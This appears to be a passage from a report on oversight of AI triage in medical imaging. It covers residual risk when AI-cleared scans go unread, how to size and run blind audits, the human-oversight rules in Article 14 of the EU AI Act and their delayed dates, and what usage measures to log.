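| Age-related macular degeneration | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

For blocked retinal veins, leaving images unread saved a great deal of work with no measurable loss of accuracy. For diabetic retinopathy, it caused each specialist to miss 15 of the roughly 450 cases in the analysis. A stricter threshold would have reduced this loss from about 3 percentage points to 1, and specialists would have had to read only about one more image in a hundred. The same change hardly helped with macular degeneration. An organisation that sets one threshold for every kind of fault may therefore leave some faults poorly covered.

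The savings also shrink when one photograph has to be checked for several diseases. Specialists would need to read 28–30% of the images to cover all three diseases, because an image goes unread only if the AI rules out every one.

Some of the images that the AI wrongly cleared showed damage from severe short-sightedness, which specialists had recorded as macular degeneration because their form had no better category. The software did not screen for that condition. The study also did not cover glaucoma, which a specialist might notice while looking for something else. If nobody reads the image, the patient loses the chance of having it noticed this way.

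The simulation could not show whether people would read the remaining images differently if they knew the AI had flagged them. Park and colleagues also excluded cases where the other two specialists disagreed, including 6–12% of images for macular degeneration. Leaving an image unread may be most dangerous in these cases.

An organisation can reasonably leave items labelled safe unread when their remaining risk has been shown to be low, the software checks for everything that matters, and having people review them properly isn't worth the expense. Otherwise someone should review them properly, or at least under a deliberate rule such as a higher recall threshold. A token review is hardest to justify, because the organisation pays for it without knowing how much it helps. But once people stop reading these items, they stop discovering the system's mistakes, so the organisation needs another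 way to find them.

### How large an audit needs to be

An audit is a careful check of randomly chosen items that the system labelled safe. Suppose the residual risk is r. The probability that n random items are all sound is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If an audit of n items finds no faults, there is 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a clean audit of 3,000 items, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, because at that risk there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no faults. A clean audit of 300 items shows only that the risk is below about 1%.

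The limit is higher if the audit finds any faults:

| Faults found | 95% upper limit on residual risk | Items needed to show a risk below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The organisation should decide on the size of the audit beforehand, because it can't claim 95% confidence if it keeps adding items until the result looks good. Choosing the minimum size is also risky. Even if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, an audit of 3,000 items will find at least one fault about a quarter of the time. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, it will find at least one nearly four times out of five.

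These numbers assume that auditors find every fault. If they find only 80%, a clean audit has to include 3,000 ÷ 0.8 = 3,750 items. For mammograms, the share of cancers that auditors find is uncertain, so a programme also has to count the cancers that doctors diagnose later.

Auditors should not know which items the system labelled safe. If they do, the label can make them less careful too, and the audit will overstate the label's reliability. If every item in the audit was labelled safe, auditors will soon guess this from how rarely they find a fault, even with the label hidden. Mixing in unlabelled items and some known faults solves this, though it adds work. Auditors also shouldn't see the first reader's verdict, and the first reader shouldn't know which items the organisation will audit.

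An audit covers only the software version and the population it sampled. To show a risk below 1 in 1,000 separately for women under and over 60, a hospital needs about 3,000 audited cases in each group, with no faults found. Residual risk also rises where faults are more common, and the software's accuracy can change. The makers of the retinal software had chosen a threshold to find 99% of cases in earlier data, but in Seoul the software missed at least 15 of 436 cases of diabetic retinopathy, or 3.4%.

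The organisation therefore has to start again after a model update, a new scanner or a change in who gets screened. Between such changes, auditors checking 60 items a week would reach 3,000 in just under a year. If the residual risk suddenly jumped to 1%, they would also have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault within five weeks. A smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.2%, could go unnoticed for much longer.

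### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's website, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers of AI systems to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to reduce the bias. The duty falls on the provider even though the organisation using the system controls some causes of over-reliance, such as workload and motivation. That organisation has to assign oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that a person relied on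 the system too much, often without knowing what the right decision was. They suggest that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

The Warwick experiments support their concern. A provider might try to comply by putting a mild warning in the manual, but the mild warning tested there had no measurable effect. Telling overseers the residual risk and giving them practice with known faults would probably do more.

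Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. That part applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include some police risk assessments. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which should include medical software for mammograms, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

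Many existing systems will have more time to comply with the rules or will never have to. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

It is unclear whether the Act will allow hospitals to leave low-risk scans unread. Hovda and colleagues understand it to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, but think a suitable definition of oversight might permit unread scans. Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to review every output, although it requires two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems. This suggests that its drafters would have written a similar rule for other systems if they had wanted one. Regular blind audits and the power to switch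 the system off might then count as oversight, though regulators or courts will have to decide.

### What to record

An organisation can't tell whether people are taking too little care unless it records what they do with labelled and unlabelled items. Most of the useful measures are easy to collect if the software logs them from the start.

| Measure, separately for each label | What it helps to detect |
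|---|---|
| Time spent on each item | People checking less as they get used to the label |
| Share of planted or known faults found | Lower human sensitivity on items labelled safe |
| Faults found in blind audits | A rise in residual risk |
| Faults that come to light later | Mistakes that both the system and the auditors missed |
| How often people overrule the label, and how often they are right | Too much or too little trust |
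| Software version, site and whether the person saw the label | Changes that make older figures unreliable |

None of these measures is enough alone. The German reading times and the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén's ratings were both hard to interpret without other measures. The most informative comparison would be to hide the label on a random share of items, where that is ethical, and record the same measures for items with and without the label.

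Reading times also need cleaning. In Norway's 441,276 logged readings, the longest lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes, presumably because a radiologist forgot to log out. When Hovda and colleagues removed the 0.6% of readings that lasted over ten minutes, the average fell from 48 to 41 seconds, while the median stayed at 25. The median is therefore the safer figure to track.
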